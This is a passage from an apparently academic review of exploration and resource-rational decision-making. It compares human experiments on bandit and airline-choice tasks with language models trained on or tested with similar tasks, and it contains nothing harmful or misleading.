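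Brändle and colleagues interpret empowerment as an intrinsic motive, meaning that people value new possibilities for their own sake. Empowerment could also be a shortcut for planning. Someone who wants to make as many elements as possible should prefer a human to an alien, because the human will lead to more successes later and, in the paid version, more money. Counting the elements that a result leads to is much easier than planning hundreds of combinations ahead, so empowerment could be a resource-rational substitute for the optimal policy. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling players how many combinations they have left. On the last one, only players who value empowerment for its own sake should still care about it.

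Prior knowledge also complicates comparisons between age groups. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, a follow-up with children and adults, points out that children bring different experience and assumptions to the game. A child who doesn't pursue empowering elements may lack the knowledge to recognise them rather than the capacity to plan.

### Carrying knowledge from one problem to the next

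In RR-RL², training across millions of games stands in for everything a person has learned before the experiment. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026) observed people as they learned across games. They asked 305 people to choose among three fictitious airlines on ten routes, with ten flights per route. Each flight was either on time or delayed. An airline's chance of being on time varied from route to route, but some airlines were better overall, so experience on one route was a useful but imperfect guide to the next.

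People improved across routes as well as within them. In the easiest condition, they chose the best airline about 0.29 more times on each successive route, so they chose it about 2.6 more times in the ten flights of the last route than in those of the first. When the airlines were more alike, the gain was only 0.09 to 0.13 per route. Familiarity with the task could explain some of this improvement, but people also tended to start a new route with an airline that had done well on earlier routes.

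The researchers compared three models of how people chose. In the first, a person plans optimally within each route but forgets everything at the end of it. In the second, the person keeps track of every plausible account of how good each airline is overall and weighs them all when planning. The third replaces the full set of accounts with D random draws from it. With D = 1, the person picks one plausible account and plans as if it were true. Suppose an airline was on time for eight of ten flights on the first route. It may be good everywhere, or it may have been unusually good there. A person following the second model considers both possibilities, while a person following the third model with D = 1 considers only one.

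The model with one draw predicted people's choices best. As the number of draws (D) increased, the fit got worse and the model needed more random error to resemble people. The one-draw model extends Thompson sampling from sampling the value of an option to sampling the general pattern behind many options. The result also agrees with Wilson and colleagues' proposal that people decide after imagining only a few possible futures.

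However, the winning model saves effort in only one part of the calculation. Within a route, it still plans over all ten flights, and the person might face any of 5,005 possible records of on-time and delayed flights when choosing. Khosravi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with shorter planning horizons, so their result doesn't depend on such elaborate planning. But they didn't quantify the effort each draw takes or show that one draw is the best trade-off between effort and earnings. One draw may have been enough, since each on-time flight earned half a cent and choosing an airline that was on time 80% of the time instead of 50% was worth only 0.15 cents per flight. If people took more draws when flights paid more, the case for resource rationality would be much stronger.

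### Language models trained on bandit tasks

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play bandit games they had not seen before. They used the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, and games with five arms and 50 rounds. Before each choice, the model received a summary of how often it had pulled each arm and the arm's average payoff, so it didn't have to keep track of past rounds.

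The researchers trained language models in several ways. One was reinforcement learning on the payoffs themselves, which is RL² with a language model in place of a small recurrent network. Another rewarded the model for choosing arms with higher true average payoffs, which removes luck from the training signal. A third rewarded it for making the same choice as UCB. The researchers also trained models directly on written examples of UCB calculations.

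The trained models performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in games six times as long as those in training, but largely because they exploited more skilfully. They were more likely than the original models to give up on the best arm early and never return to it. Models trained with reinforcement learning to imitate UCB often got more reward than UCB did, by abandoning arms after a few poor payoffs.

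One of the researchers' example prompts suggests why imitation can produce this result. After 20 pulls, the arm with the best average so far is at 1.015 over seven pulls, and another returned −0.249 on its only pull. With the researchers' small exploration bonus, UCB scores these arms 1.34 and 0.62, so it picks the first, as pure exploitation would. A model can match UCB in situations like this without learning anything about the value of information.

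Maximising average reward can also favour early exploitation despite its risks, as in Villar and colleagues' simulated trial. This objective doesn't require an agent to avoid occasional disasters. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their models with people, so their results don't show how human-like the models' exploration is. Geana's participants in the horizon task made the opposite error, giving up too much reward for information. The findings about models cover two fairly small ones and shouldn't be extended to later or larger models.

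### People and language models on the same task

A comparison with people shows a different weakness. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates gathering information from using it. In its task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and each of the others 50% of the time. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then says which one is biased. Only the final answer counts, so the player gives up no reward by exploring.

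By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5% if the first press of A gives red and falls to 6.25% if it gives green. The best strategy in this task is always to press the available button most likely to be biased. The researchers sometimes blocked some of the buttons to see whether players would turn to the next most likely one.

The researchers tested 46 people, who played 100 games each, and a range of language models including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b. An optimal player would be right 67.8% of the time. People were right about 61% of the time, similar to the best models. To find the source of each player's errors, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have been right with the evidence that player had gathered. The gap between the optimum and this figure comes from poor sampling, and the gap between this figure and the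 player's actual accuracy comes from poor inference.

Several models matched or exceeded people at inference when they could reason at length. Every model sampled worse than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. Some of this gap may come from invalid responses, since the models could choose a blocked button and people could not. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, which is nearly the opposite of the early exploitation in the trained Qwen models.

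The comparison also varies the amount of computation per decision, which RR-RL² holds fixed. Among the eight models tested with both more and less reasoning, extended reasoning reduced losses from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points but losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. More reasoning did little for exploration in these models, even though gpt-oss-20b, at its higher reasoning setting, produced more text before each sampling choice than before its final answer. Limited thinking time may still restrict exploration in people, but an agent with more time also needs a good way to decide what to find out.

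The two studies give little reason to expect human-like exploration from meta-training alone. Chen and colleagues trained agents that earned good average rewards but explored in a risky way. Guiomar and colleagues tested general-purpose models that they hadn't trained on the task, so their results show only that broad training doesn't guarantee human-like sampling. Centaur explores much as people do in the horizon task, but it learned from people's choices. Binz and Schulz obtained a closer match to people from reward alone by adding a limit on description length, which neither of the newer studies included.

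### What researchers have tested in larger tasks

Generalisation is the best-supported shortcut in these studies, because models that included it predicted choices that researchers had not used to fit the models. The airline experiment compared coarse calculation with full calculation, and the results favoured coarse calculation. Neither result shows that people chose the shortcut because it gave the best results for the effort. None of the studies of people measured effort or raised the stakes to see whether people would put in more.

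The effect of the horizon also remains largely untested in richer settings. In Wu and colleagues' search task every round had 20 choices, every airline route had ten flights, and the food-delivery customers and game players could continue as long as they liked. A long game doesn't necessarily make people seek uncertainty. Witte and colleagues found that people avoided uncertain arms in a restless bandit that ran for 200 choices without a break, although its drifting payoffs made information go out of date.

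Researchers have assumed, but not tested, that the storage limit also applies to larger games. Binz and Schulz's networks played games with at most four arms, and the order in which strategies emerged there may not hold with 64. When a player can try fewer than a third of the options, knowing that neighbouring options give similar rewards is probably more useful than a precise measure of uncertainty. A network with little storage might therefore learn to generalise before it learns to seek information. That would fit people's behaviour with the striped patterns, where they generalised as usual but sought information less. Training RR-RL² on Wu and colleagues' search task would show whether the theory implies this order of learning.
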